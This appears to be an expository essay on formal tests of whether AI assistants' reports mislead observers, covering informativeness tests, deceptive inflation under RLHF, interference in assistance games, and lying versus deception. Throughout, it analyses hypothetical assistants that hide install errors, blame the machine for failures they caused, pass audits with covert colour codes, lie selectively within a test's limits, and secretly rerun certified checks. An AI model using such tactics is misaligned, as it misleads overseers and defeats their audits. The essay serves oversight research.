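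A companion paper, *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (Xu and Zhao, 2025), gives a recipe for building such signals when only part of the state is private. The first step is to release the permitted information about the private part while revealing as little as possible about everything else. The second is to add a signal that reveals as much as possible about the rest without further changing beliefs about the private part. One of the resulting signals could serve as the baseline. But the informativeness test sets only a minimum, so an assistant that publishes every medical record passes it. Confidentiality needs a separate upper limit on what the agent reveals.

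### Which facts count as states?

An assistant can be perfectly informative about whether a job failed and still conceal that it caused the failure. Suppose half of all jobs succeed, a quarter fail because of the machine, and a quarter fail because of the assistant. The baseline policy misses a fifth of the failures but names the right cause for the rest. The assistant reports every failure but always blames the machine.

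| State | Baseline: "ok" | Baseline: "machine" | Baseline: "assistant" | Actual: "ok" | Actual: "machine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine's fault | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Assistant's fault | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

If the only states are success and failure, the assistant passes the test because its messages always identify the state. If the two kinds of failure count as separate states, it fails the test because its messages are the same for both, and no garbling of those messages can distinguish the two.

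Anyone who cares about the cause bears this loss. For example, an observer deciding whether to withdraw the assistant's access to the machine might gain 1 from withdrawing it if the assistant caused a failure, lose 1 from withdrawing it otherwise, and get 0 from leaving it in place. The baseline's reports are worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 per job to this observer, while the assistant's are worth nothing because both causes are equally likely after a report of "machine".

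Passing on fine-grained states does imply passing on coarser ones. Let g be a group of states, such as all failures, and let w(θ | g) be the probability of each state within the group. The probability of a signal for the whole group is its average over the group's states, using these weights. If the agent passes on the fine-grained states with garbling G, then

P₀(t | g) = Σ_θ w(θ | g) Σₛ G(t | s) P(s | θ) = Σₛ G(t | s) P(s | g),

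so the same G works for the groups. The weights have to be the same for both policies, which rules out an agent whose actions change how often each kind of failure happens.

The assistant that blames the machine shows that the converse fails. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* contains a stranger example, in which a report that carries no information about the cause beats one that does. In a version adapted to the job example, the alarm reporter is the baseline. Suppose half of the failures are crashes and half are corrupted outputs. The alarm reporter prints "error" after a random half of each kind. A second assistant, the crash reporter, prints "error" after every crash and "ok" after everything else. When the states are success and failure, the test cannot distinguish the two assistants, because both print "error" after half of all failures and never after a success. The crash reporter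 therefore passes.

Another observer must decide whether to repair the output by hand. A repair gains 1 if the output was corrupted, loses 1 in wasted work if it was fine, and yields 0 after a crash, when there is nothing to repair. After an "error" from the alarm reporter, the output is corrupted half the time, so a repair gains 0.5 on average. The alarm reporter sends "error" on a quarter of jobs, so its reports are worth 0.125 per job. With the crash reporter, an "error" means there is nothing to repair, and after "ok" the output is twice as likely to be fine as corrupted, so the observer never attempts a repair and gains nothing. The crash reporter therefore fails on the three states.

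The alarm reporter is the crash reporter with the kind of failure erased and "error" printed at the average rate for all failures. Erasing the kind of failure destroys information in the usual sense, since the crash reporter's messages reduce the entropy of the three states by 0.81 bits on average and the alarm reporter's by only 0.31. But the observer who repairs outputs is better off with the alarm reporter.

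The two verdicts are compatible because they cover different decision problems. The test on success and failure covers only observers whose payoffs depend only on whether the job failed. It doesn't cover an observer who repairs outputs, because their payoffs also depend on how the job failed. Splitting states can turn a pass into a fail, but grouping them for both policies at once never can.

Finer states protect more observers, but many of these are hypothetical, because for any detail, someone can invent a decision problem in which it matters. If the states include a job's running time to the millisecond and the baseline prints it, an assistant that rounds to the nearest second fails. Choosing the states therefore requires a judgment about which facts people could reasonably want to act on. When an assistant's own conduct is in question, those facts should include what it did.

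### Comparing policies by how good they look

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also compares a policy with a reference policy, but it measures how much the policy leads a human evaluator to overestimate its results. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of an AI system's attempts at a task and the system learns to produce what they prefer. The evaluators see only part of each attempt, such as a log file.

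Let G be the true value of an attempt, and let G_obs be the value that the evaluator expects on average, given what they can see. The overestimate is max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimate is max(0, G − G_obs). Averaging G over a policy's attempts gives its true performance J, and averaging G_obs gives its apparent performance J_obs. Two definitions follow:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to the reference policy if its average overestimate and its apparent performance are both higher.
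- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate and its true performance are both lower. It pays too much to make a good impression.

Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. RLHF that ignores the evaluator's limited view then favours policies with the highest apparent performance. If such a policy is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly optimal policy that looks worse. This follows because, for any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals J_obs − J. The favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so this difference is larger, which requires a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate or both.

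The definitions need a model of the observer, in the form of a table of what the evaluator believes after each possible observation. The theorem also assumes that evaluators choose between attempts at random, with probabilities that favour the attempt they expect to be better and depend on the difference in expected value. The beliefs can be anything, but they stay the same when the policy changes. Lang and colleagues also show that if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly, apparent and true performance are equal, so a policy cannot look better on average than it is. They call this case unrealistic, but the informativeness test assumes it.

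### Two verdicts on hidden error messages

In one of their examples, an assistant can install graphics software. It can log the result normally or redirect error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the assistant never having attempted the installation. Not attempting it is worth 5 more than a visible failure and 6 more than a hidden one.

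This evaluator rates an empty log 6p lower than not attempting the installation, and a visible failure 5 lower. It therefore rates hiding the error above showing it whenever p is below 5/6. If half of all installations fail and p is 0.5, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overrates each hidden failure by 3, or 1.5 on average across all installations, whereas normal logging causes no overestimate.

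Whether the informativeness test catches an assistant that hides installation errors can depend on the choice of states. With normal logging as the baseline and success and failure as the states, the assistant passes. Successful installations still leave a message, so an observer who knows the policy can read an empty log as a failure. But if the assistant also rightly skips the installation on machines without a suitable graphics card, and "skipped" is a third state, the assistant fails. An empty log can then mean either a failure or a skipped installation, which normal logging would have told apart.

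The reporters from the running example show other ways in which the two approaches differ. Let a successful job be worth 1 and a failed one 0, so true performance is 0.5 for every reporter, and let the evaluator be a face-value observer:

| Reporter | Average overestimate | Average underestimate | Apparent performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Suppressing | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
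| Reversed | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Relative to the baseline, the suppressing reporter shows deceptive inflation. If the evaluator learns the suppressing policy, the reporter's apparent performance falls back to 0.5 and the deceptive inflation disappears, but the reporter still fails the informativeness test. The reversed reporter misleads the face-value observer most, but passes both tests. It doesn't show deceptive inflation because its errors make it look worse as often as better.

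The informativeness test does not penalize overjustification. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant tries to prove that it installed a package by filling the log with details that the user would rather not see. Extra detail can only help an assistant pass the test, because the test does not account for the time spent reading it.

Deceptive inflation is the more useful concept for a developer who wants to know what RLHF will reward, because real evaluators don't know the policy. Its weak point is the table of beliefs. Lang and colleagues gave this table to the learning algorithm in four small simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had learned a suboptimal policy. The algorithm then found the optimal policy in three of them, once by luck. In the fourth, successful installations looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the algorithm could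 not learn from the feedback how much the user minded the suppression.

Later work has mostly tried to fix or avoid the problem shown in this table. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats ordinary RLHF as a case where the assumed model of the evaluator doesn't cover the evaluator's real beliefs, so the paper's guarantee of learning the right goal doesn't apply. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises whenever evaluators are uncertain, including about the future, and proposes asking them for feedback on outcomes they have already experienced.

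Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that nobody can write down such beliefs by hand for open-ended conversations. They restate the theorem as a bound. If a policy looks optimal but isn't, its evaluation error J_obs − J must exceed that of a truly optimal policy by at least the gap in true performance between the two. As a remedy, they train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and describe any deception it finds. A fixed verifier checks each accusation against the record and penalizes the agent if the record supports the accusation.

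They prove that with a perfect verifier, the agent is honest and the monitor accurate in every equilibrium, provided that some truly optimal policy is honest and the penalties outweigh anything the agent could gain by deceiving. The result still holds if the verifier's errors are smaller than half the reward for a correct accusation and the penalties meet a similar condition. In experiments with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It also raised task success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. It worked even when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. This approach needs a complete record of what the agent did and a verifier that can recognize deception in it, but it doesn't need a table of the evaluator's beliefs or the agent's signal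 probabilities.

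## Should the test apply to single actions or to whole policies?

The informativeness test compares policies, but a monitor usually sees one action at a time, such as an assistant deleting a line from a log. Taken by itself, deleting a line can only garble the log. But if the assistant deletes lines according to a rule, an observer who knows the rule may learn more from the shortened log than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues studied this difference between actions and policies for an assistant whose goals match the observer's exactly.

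### Same goal, different information

The model is the *partially observable assistance game*. A person and an AI assistant act in a world whose state changes over time, depending on what both of them do. Each sees only part of the state and can affect what the other sees. They receive the same payoff, but only the person knows which outcomes it rewards, so the assistant has to infer this from the person's behaviour.

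A policy in this game can depend on everything the player has seen and done so far. An *optimal policy pair* is a policy for the person and a policy for the assistant that together achieve the highest possible expected payoff. Each policy is a best response to the other, which assumes that each player knows how the other behaves. Because the two share a goal, an assistant in an optimal pair hides something only if doing so does not lower the person's expected payoff overall.

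In one simple game, the optimal assistant hides nothing. The assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off by default, and the installation succeeds half the time. It can turn logging on first or install the software without a log. The person then decides whether to run an experiment. As with using the job's output in the running example, running the experiment yields 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, and not running it yields 0. Without a log, the person therefore doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and can expect 0.5. The optimal assistant turns logging on, even though this exposes its failures. By contrast, the assistant trained by RLHF in the previous section learned to hide its errors because its training rewarded the evaluator's impression of the result.

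### When does an action interfere?

Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if the assistant has an alternative action that meets two conditions:

- It has the same effect on the state of the world and on the immediate payoff.
- Whatever the person does, it gives them strictly more informative observations. The observations under the interfering action are a garbling of those under the alternative, but not the other way round.

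Installing without a log interferes, because turning logging on gives the person more information without changing the chance of success. A policy interferes "at the action level" if it might take an interfering action in at least one situation.

The definition requires equal effects because an assistant sometimes has to trade information against results. If logging made installations fail more often, leaving it off would not count as interference. But the requirement is so strict that it creates a loophole. If the log takes up a kilobyte of disk space and the state includes free disk space, the two actions have different effects, and the definition no longer applies.

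The definition also ignores what the person already knows. An assistant that hides the machine's Linux version counts as interfering even if the person saw the version a minute ago and it cannot have changed. If the assistant can show either the Linux version or a new and useful fact, but not both, showing the version again does not count as interfering, because neither display is a garbling of the other. Emmons and colleagues regard these as minor defects, since their theorems don't depend on them. The defects would matter more to someone who used the definition to monitor a real assistant, because repeated information is common in practice.

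### An assistant with no private information

An assistant has no private information if the person can use their own observations to work out everything the assistant has seen. In that case, at least one optimal policy pair contains no interfering actions.

The proof extends the copying argument behind Blackwell's theorem. It starts with an optimal pair of policies in which neither player randomizes and the assistant sometimes interferes. In the new pair, the assistant replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative. Each time, the person garbles the new observation to recreate what they would have seen before, then responds as they would have originally. The world develops as it did under the original pair, so the payoff is the same and the new pair is also optimal.

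The person has to know when to garble, and they can because the assistant's choices depend only on things the person can also work out. They also have to remember the recreated observations, since later decisions may depend on them. The model gives players no private memory for these, so the proof includes a lemma showing that a policy without this memory can produce the same behaviour.

### Hiding software versions to show which ones work

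The argument breaks down when the assistant knows something that the person doesn't. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which versions are compatible, but it can communicate only by hiding versions from the list. The person then tries to install one version, and both score 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

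The assistant can hide any subset of the ten versions, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices. The 1,023 choices that hide at least one version all interfere, because anyone with the full list could cross out the same versions.

Yet the best policy is to hide every incompatible version. The reason is easiest to see with just two versions, both available:

| Compatible versions | Full list | Filtered list |
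|---|---|---|
| Only version 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Only version 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The full list is the same in all three cases, but the filtered list shows which case it is. The person could cross version 2 off a full list but wouldn't know when to do so. Each act of hiding is a fixed garbling, but the policy chooses the garbling according to the state, so the filtered list is not a garbling of the full one.

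In Emmons and colleagues' formal model of the ten-version game, all combinations of availability and compatibility in which at least one version works are equally likely. There are 4¹⁰ − 3¹⁰ = 989,527 such combinations. With the full list, the person's best strategy is to pick any listed version, which works in 1,023 × 512 = 523,776 of them, or 53%. With the filtered list, the person always succeeds.

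Every optimal policy pair in this game therefore includes interfering actions. The person doesn't need to know about the filter, because a face-value observer, who takes the filtered list to be complete, also picks a version that works.

That observer does end up falsely believing that the hidden versions are unavailable. This does no harm if they only want to install the package on this machine, but it could mislead someone looking for a version to copy to another machine. The result of the informativeness test likewise depends on which states are chosen. With the full list as the baseline, the filter passes if the states describe which versions work on this machine. It fails if they describe which versions are available. It also fails if they describe both availability and compatibility, because neither list is then a garbling of the other.

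The assistant does not need to interfere if it can talk to the person. Emmons and colleagues prove that if an assistant has a free channel with room for everything it has seen, some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions. The assistant reports all its observations and does not interfere with what the person sees. The person then knows what the assistant knows, can work out what it would have hidden, and can copy their own earlier behaviour as before. In the software game, the assistant would show the full list and note which versions are compatible.

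The theorem assumes that reading and understanding messages takes the person no time or effort. Emmons and colleagues doubt this holds in practice, so they expect assistants to have reasons to interfere even when they can send text.

### Judging the whole policy

The policy-level definition compares rules for choosing actions. At a given step, the assistant's rule interferes if another rule would have the same effects on the world and the payoff but give the person strictly more informative observations, whatever the person does. The comparison assumes that the person knows which rule the assistant is using.

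The test can give different verdicts on a single action and on a whole policy. Suppose a thermometer normally displays a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm. The assistant has better information about the temperature and can overwrite the display with any number. Judged on its own, each overwriting action interferes, because a display fixed at 12 gives the person no information about the temperature. But an assistant that always writes its best estimate may give the person far more information than the normal display would.

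The definition can also count doing nothing as interference. An assistant that knows a door is locked could try the handle where the person can see, which would show the person that the door is locked and leave it as it was. Under the definition, an assistant that stays away from the door therefore interferes.

Every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level. The argument again starts with replacing a policy with a more informative one and letting the person garble the result. But there are infinitely many policies, since the assistant can randomize with any probabilities, so the replacements might never end.

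To avoid this, the proof goes through the game one step at a time. The rule chosen at each step is one that leaves the person least uncertain about the state, as measured by average entropy, among all the rules that belong to some optimal pair given the steps already settled. Such a rule exists because average entropy varies continuously with the rule and the set of optimal rules is closed and bounded. Any strictly more informative rule would also be optimal, because the person could garble its signals and get the same payoff as before. But it would have strictly lower average entropy, which is impossible because the chosen rule has the lowest average entropy of any optimal rule.

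The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal pair is free of interference, but others may not be. Finding any optimal pair is also NEXP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Taken literally, the definition given by Emmons and colleagues implies that the software filter interferes at the policy level, although they say it does not. Some version always works in their formal game, so the filtered list is never blank, and the assistant could use a blank list as an extra signal. Suppose it filters as before but hides everything when version 1 is the only compatible one. A person who knows this rule reads a blank list as "version 1", so they can always recover the filtered list. They also learn that no other version is compatible, which the filtered list would not have told them. The ordinary filter is therefore a garbling of this policy, so it interferes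 under the definition.

The problem comes from comparing a policy with every conceivable alternative, including codes nobody would want an assistant to use, so comparing the policy with a fixed baseline avoids it.

### Faking a choice to learn a preference

A policy without interference may also rely on a code that people would find unnatural. In another of Emmons and colleagues' games, a person chooses between two machines to run a job. Each machine is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and CPU machines come with Intel or AMD chips. The person has a strong preference between GPUs and CPUs and a weak one between Intel and AMD. The assistant doesn't know these preferences, but it will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the person.

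Suppose both machines on offer now are CPU machines, one with each brand of chip. Getting the preferred brand is worth 1, and getting the preferred type of machine later is worth 10. Assume also that each preference is equally likely to go either way and that the two are independent. The players then have three main possibilities:

| What happens now | Expected payoff now | Expected payoff later | Total |
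|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows the true machines, person picks the preferred brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Assistant makes one machine look like a GPU machine, person picks the preferred type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Assistant shows the true machines, person uses the choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

When the person picks the preferred brand, the assistant learns nothing about whether they prefer GPUs or CPUs and has to guess later. Faking a GPU machine reveals the preference that matters but leaves the brand to chance. The code works just as well as faking. For example, the person might pick the first machine if they prefer GPUs and the second if they prefer CPUs, regardless of what the machines are.

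This game doesn't contradict the theorem because the code makes an optimal pair without interference possible, but the person has to give up the better machine to send a message. Emmons and colleagues say that a person *acts naively* if they take the option with the highest immediate payoff whenever their choice has no effect on the state of the world. They prove that in some games, every optimal pair includes either a person who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both levels. This can happen even if the assistant has no private information or can send the person messages, because the assistant lacks information that only the person has. The problem disappears if both can send messages freely, because the assistant can then ask, although Emmons and colleagues point out that asking before every decision would be a burden.

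Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study whether a person and an assistant can learn to coordinate through repeated interaction. In their model, the person sees the state, and the assistant sees only the person's actions. If both follow suitable learning algorithms, their total payoff is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would achieve, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over time. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Two players can therefore secure part of the best joint payoff without agreeing on a code in advance, but the guarantee requires the person to follow such an algorithm too.

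Most people would call the fake GPU machine a deception, and it also fails the informativeness test. Take the true display as the baseline and the machines on offer as the state. If the assistant makes two CPU machines look like a mixed pair, it fails because the person can no longer tell them from a real mixed pair. The person still gains on average, because the assistant makes a better choice for them later. Blackwell's theorem covers only what observers can achieve through their own decisions, so failing the test does not show that the observer is worse off overall.

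Emmons and colleagues also identify a reason to interfere with a person who makes mistakes when choosing between options. A later section discusses this reason.

### Two blank screens

The software filter shows that a rule against interfering actions can forbid something useful, but the same mechanism can also carry information past an auditor. Suppose the assistant in the job example can either print the baseline reporter's word or show a plain red or blue screen. A screen that is always the same color carries no information about the job. But if the assistant knows the true result and shows red after every success and blue after every failure, an observer who knows the code guesses correctly on every job, compared with 80% for the baseline.

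Someone who thinks the colours are decoration learns nothing from them and is right only half the time. The policy still passes the informativeness test, because the test assumes an observer who knows the policy. In practice, the code might be available only to another program, while the engineer in charge sees a screen change colour for no apparent reason.

A mixture of two ways of reporting can also be less informative than either one alone. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin before each job and prints the baseline's word after heads and the other word after tails, without revealing the toss. Each way of reporting is as informative as the baseline, since the second is the reversed reporter. But the probability of "ok" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 after a success and also 0.5 after a failure, so the reports carry no information about whether the job succeeded.

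All four combinations of verdicts are therefore possible:

| Policy | Each display on its own | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always print the baseline's word | passes | passes |
| Red after success, blue after failure | fails | passes |
| Coin toss between the baseline's word and its opposite | passes | fails |
| Always red | fails | fails |

A short calculation shows where the extra information in the colour code comes from. Let c(d | θ) be the probability that the assistant chooses display d in state θ, and let D_d(s | θ) be the probability that display d produces signal s. The observer then faces the experiment

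P(s | θ) = Σ_d c(d | θ) D_d(s | θ).

Suppose every display is a garbling of the baseline. If c is the same in every state, P is a mixture of garblings with fixed weights, which is also a garbling of the baseline. So the choice of display must depend on the state for the policy to give the observer any information that the baseline would not. An auditor who suspects a hidden code should check for this dependence, since inspecting the displays one by one won't reveal the code.

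### How many bits does an open message need?

If a developer bans such codes, the assistant has to put what it knows into messages that others can read and check. In 2026, Saravanan, Salla and Kota, in *Auditable Bits or Covert Influence?*, worked out how long those messages have to be in a one-shot assistance game. Their safety rule forbids the sender to manipulate the receiver's observations. The *safe revelation complexity* of a game M is the smallest amount of explicit communication that still allows optimal cooperation under this rule. For messages of fixed length, the paper's abstract gives it as

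SRC(M) = ⌈log₂ χ(G_M)⌉ bits,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The graph G_M records which pieces of the sender's private information the receiver must be able to tell apart. Each point stands for something the sender might know. A line joins two points if they call for different best actions given something the receiver might have seen. Two points can share a message only if no line joins them. The smallest number of messages is therefore the graph's *chromatic number* χ, the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour.

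For example, suppose the assistant knows whether a job succeeded, crashed, timed out or produced corrupted output, and the observer has seen nothing. The observer should use the output after a success, rerun the job after a crash or a timeout, and repair the output if it is corrupted. Crashes and timeouts call for the same action, so they can share a message. Three messages are therefore enough, and encoding them takes ⌈log₂ 3⌉ = 2 bits.

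Over many independent repetitions, each message can cover several jobs, and the number of bits needed per job falls to a quantity called *conditional graph entropy*. Suppose half of the jobs succeed, a quarter produce corrupted output, an eighth crash and an eighth time out. Crashes and timeouts share a message, so the three messages have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits per job. But calculating the exact minimum for a single game can be hard. Saravanan and colleagues show that every finite graph arises from some game, so the problem is as hard as finding the chromatic number of an arbitrary graph, which is NP-hard.

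They also construct games in which the sender can get around the safety rule completely. Every display available to the sender is strictly less informative than an approved baseline, but the receiver can infer everything needed from which display the sender chooses, so no explicit communication is required. This generalises the trick with the coloured screens. An auditor would find no information in the messages and would see that each display is less informative than the approved baseline.

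### Choosing a level

Testing the whole policy makes sense when the question is whether an informed observer has lost anything. Blackwell's theorem applies to the experiment the observer faces, which depends on when the assistant takes each action as well as on what the action shows. A test of single actions would reject the software filter, which helps everyone who wants to install the package, and would accept the coin toss, which makes the reports worthless.

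Testing single actions is more useful for a monitor or permission system that must approve an action without knowing the policy behind it. A rule that forbids interfering actions would stop the coloured screens and the fake GPU machine. It would also stop the software filter, but an assistant that can send messages could instead leave the full list in place and say which versions are compatible. In one-shot games, safe revelation complexity gives a lower limit on how much the assistant would have to say. It doesn't measure how long a person needs to read the message or whether they will understand it.

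A developer can get a guarantee about the whole policy from a simple restriction on actions. Suppose the assistant must leave the baseline's signal unchanged and may only add messages next to it. Every policy that does this passes the informativeness test, because an observer can recover the baseline's experiment by ignoring the additions. The restriction rules out both the coin toss and replacing the baseline's word with a coloured screen, but it does not require the added messages to be true.

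## Can an agent lie and still pass?

An agent can lie in every message and still pass the informativeness test. The reversed reporter does so, because an observer who knows its words are swapped can swap them back.

The harm done by the lie depends on what the observer believes about the code. Here are the results for an observer who guesses the state, and for the observer from the running example who loses 2 by using bad output:

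| Observer's belief about the reversed reporter | Correct guesses | Payoff per job |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the words are swapped | 80% | 0.2 |
| Thinks either code equally likely | 50% | 0 |
| Takes the words at face value | 20% | −0.7 |

The observer in the middle row learns nothing, although the baseline and reversed policies each pass on their own. If the observer thinks the words are honest with probability q, the probability of success after "ok" is 0.2 + 0.6q. Using the output requires a probability of at least 2/3, so the observer must be at least 78% sure that the words are honest to act on "ok". If they are less than 22% sure, they can use the output when the agent reports "error" instead. Between these values, they ignore the reports. The guarantee therefore protects an observer who knows the agent's policy, but not one who knows only that it passes.

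Some observers may not want to assign probabilities to the possible codes. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) models this case by treating uncertainty about which experiment produced a message as ambiguity. An observer who judges each plan by its worst case would also ignore the reports, since interpreting them by either code could make the observer right only 20% of the time.

### Lying, deception and damage

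Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates three ideas that everyday talk about dishonesty runs together:

- A message is a *lie* if the speaker believes that its accepted meaning is false. This requires a shared language but no theory of how the listener will react.
- A message is *deceptive* if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have done.
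- A message is *damaging* if another message would have led the listener to a better decision, given the true state.

"Further from the truth" has an exact meaning. Let μ(· | m) be the listener's beliefs after message m. Then m is deceptive in state θ if there is a message n, after which the listener gives θ a positive probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that rules θ out. The beliefs after m are those after n diluted with something certainly false. With two states, this just means that n would have given the truth a higher probability.

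Sobel's speaker observes the state, but the assistant knows only the result of its check, so we treat that result as the state for now. The baseline reporter never lies, and the reversed reporter always does. The reversed reporter doesn't deceive an observer who knows the reports are reversed, because that observer always works out what the check showed, but it always deceives an observer who takes the reports at face value.

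The suppressing reporter lies when it replaces an "error" with "ok", and this is deceptive even for an observer who knows the policy. After "ok", that observer thinks there is a one in three chance that the check showed a failure, whereas printing "error" would have made them certain of it.

Damage also differs from the loss that the informativeness test measures. If an observer knows the suppressing policy and would lose 2 by using bad output, they rerun every job. No message can damage them, because their decision never changes, but they are still 0.2 per job worse off than with the baseline.

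Sobel's relabelling lemma explains why a speaker can lie and still be as informative as an honest one. It concerns *cheap talk*, where messages affect payoffs only through the listener's response. Renaming the messages one-to-one in any equilibrium gives another equilibrium, provided the listener responds to each new name as they did to the old one. So whenever the listener takes more than one action in an equilibrium, a dishonest speaker could produce the same actions in the same states, and one cannot tell from these outcomes whether the speaker lies.

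But the lemma changes the listener's reading along with the speaker's words, and a face-value observer's reading stays fixed. Listeners also have reason to keep the usual reading when most speakers are honest. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* discusses the philosopher Manolo Martínez's view that a signal is a codeword in a code that sender and receiver build jointly, which makes it odd to call a single codeword deceptive. A reader replied that most agents use the shared code in a way that helps listeners who take it literally, and that deceivers exploit the resulting trust. That seems right to me for the reversed reporter among many honest ones, and a test of one agent's table cannot detect this harm.

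### Room for selective lies

Sobel judges messages one at a time, while the informativeness test averages over all of them. An agent that knows more than the honest baseline can therefore tell some lies and still pass. Suppose the assistant always knows the true result. It prints "ok" after every success and after a share x of failures, and "error" after the rest. If success and failure are equally likely beforehand, the probability of success is 0 after "error" and 1 / (1 + x) after "ok". The assistant passes as long as the probability after "ok" is at least 0.8, so it can lie about up to a quarter of all failures.

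At that limit, the observer who loses 2 on bad output gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 per job, compared with 0.2 from the baseline. But whenever the assistant hides a failure, this observer is 80% sure the job succeeded, when a report of "error" would have been true. Sobel describes the same pattern in cheap talk, where a rational listener isn't deceived on average and knows that some messages will mislead, but still makes worse decisions in some states. If the only states are success and failure, the assistant can also choose which failures to hide, such as the ones it caused.

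These lies don't make a face-value observer worse off on average either. With two states and two words, an agent can pass and still harm such an observer only by reversing the words. To see why, let A be what the observer gains in a success by hearing "ok" instead of "error", and B what they lose in a failure, both multiplied by the prior probability of the state. Because the observer responds optimally to the baseline, B lies between A/4 and 4A. If the agent prints "ok" with probability x after success and y after failure, the observer's payoff changes by

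A(x − 0.8) − B(y − 0.2).

An agent that passes without reversing the words has x ≥ 4y and 1 − x ≤ (1 − y)/4. The first inequality makes the change non-negative at B = 4A, and the second makes it non-negative at B = A/4. Since the change is linear in B, it is also non-negative for every B between these values. This result does not extend to agents with more than two signals.

### Calibrated beliefs about a dishonest agent

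Beliefs are *calibrated* if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's fixed policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even if the assistant interferes with their observations. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, the person needs to know its initial policy and its rule for changing it. Because of these results, they chose the word "interference" over "deception".

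They add that a calibrated prior over the assistant's possible policies is enough. This protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 5% of assistants are reversed and the rest follow the baseline. An observer who knows this but can't tell which kind they have will put the chance of success after "ok" at 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. That is correct across all assistants, but with a reversed assistant, only 20% of the jobs reported as "ok" succeed. Every message from that assistant is also deceptive in Sobel's sense, because the other word would have left the observer closer to the truth about the check.

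### How could an observer come to know the policy?

A developer could publish the agent's table of probabilities, but observers would still need evidence that the agent follows it. Message counts are weak evidence. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) gives the example of a used-car seller who promises to pass all good cars, which make up 30% of the stock, and three sevenths of the bad ones, so buyers expect 60% of cars to pass. The seller can secretly fail every good car and pass six sevenths of the bad ones, and 60% will still pass. The seller profits from the switch because unsold good cars are worth keeping. Likewise, if half of all jobs succeed, the baseline and reversed reporters both print "ok" half the time.

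A longer record of messages may not help the receiver detect lies. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a receiver who sees messages over many periods but never learns the states. If the states are independent from one period to the next, the receiver cannot detect any deviation that preserves how often each message is sent. If successes and failures come in streaks, the order of the messages can expose some deviations. But the order won't expose the reversed reporter if both kinds of streak follow the same pattern, because swapping the words then produces an equally likely sequence.

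Uncertainty about the success rate makes the problem worse. If "ok" appears on 62% of jobs in the long run, that fits both a baseline reporter with a 70% success rate and a reversed reporter with a 30% success rate. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) analyses this kind of identification problem. Two Bayesians who see the same endless sequence of signals can learn its frequencies and still disagree about the underlying fact, because they started with different views of what the signals mean. The paper proves that even a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about the signals can lead to substantial lasting disagreement.

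Learning the true results of some jobs changes this. Each time a word matches the result, the observer multiplies the odds that the reporter is the baseline rather than the reversed one by 4, and each mismatch divides them by 4. An observer who starts with even odds and sees four matches in five checked jobs ends up with odds of 64 to 1. This works only if the agent keeps the same policy on jobs that nobody checks.

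Another option is to make the agent prove that it followed the published rule. Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, shows why a certificate on each message isn't enough. A regulator who commits to a randomized rule for disclosing the results of bank stress tests could look at the signal drawn and withhold it if unfavourable. Every signal that depositors see would have a valid certificate, but the selection would be biased.

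The same can happen with the job reports. Suppose certified software performs the baseline's check, with independent errors on each run, and the assistant secretly reruns it whenever it prints "error". With one retry allowed, "ok" appears after 96% of successes and 36% of failures. For the observer who loses 2 on bad output, the value of the reports falls from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.36 × 2 = 0.12. With unlimited retries it falls to zero, because every job is eventually reported as "ok".

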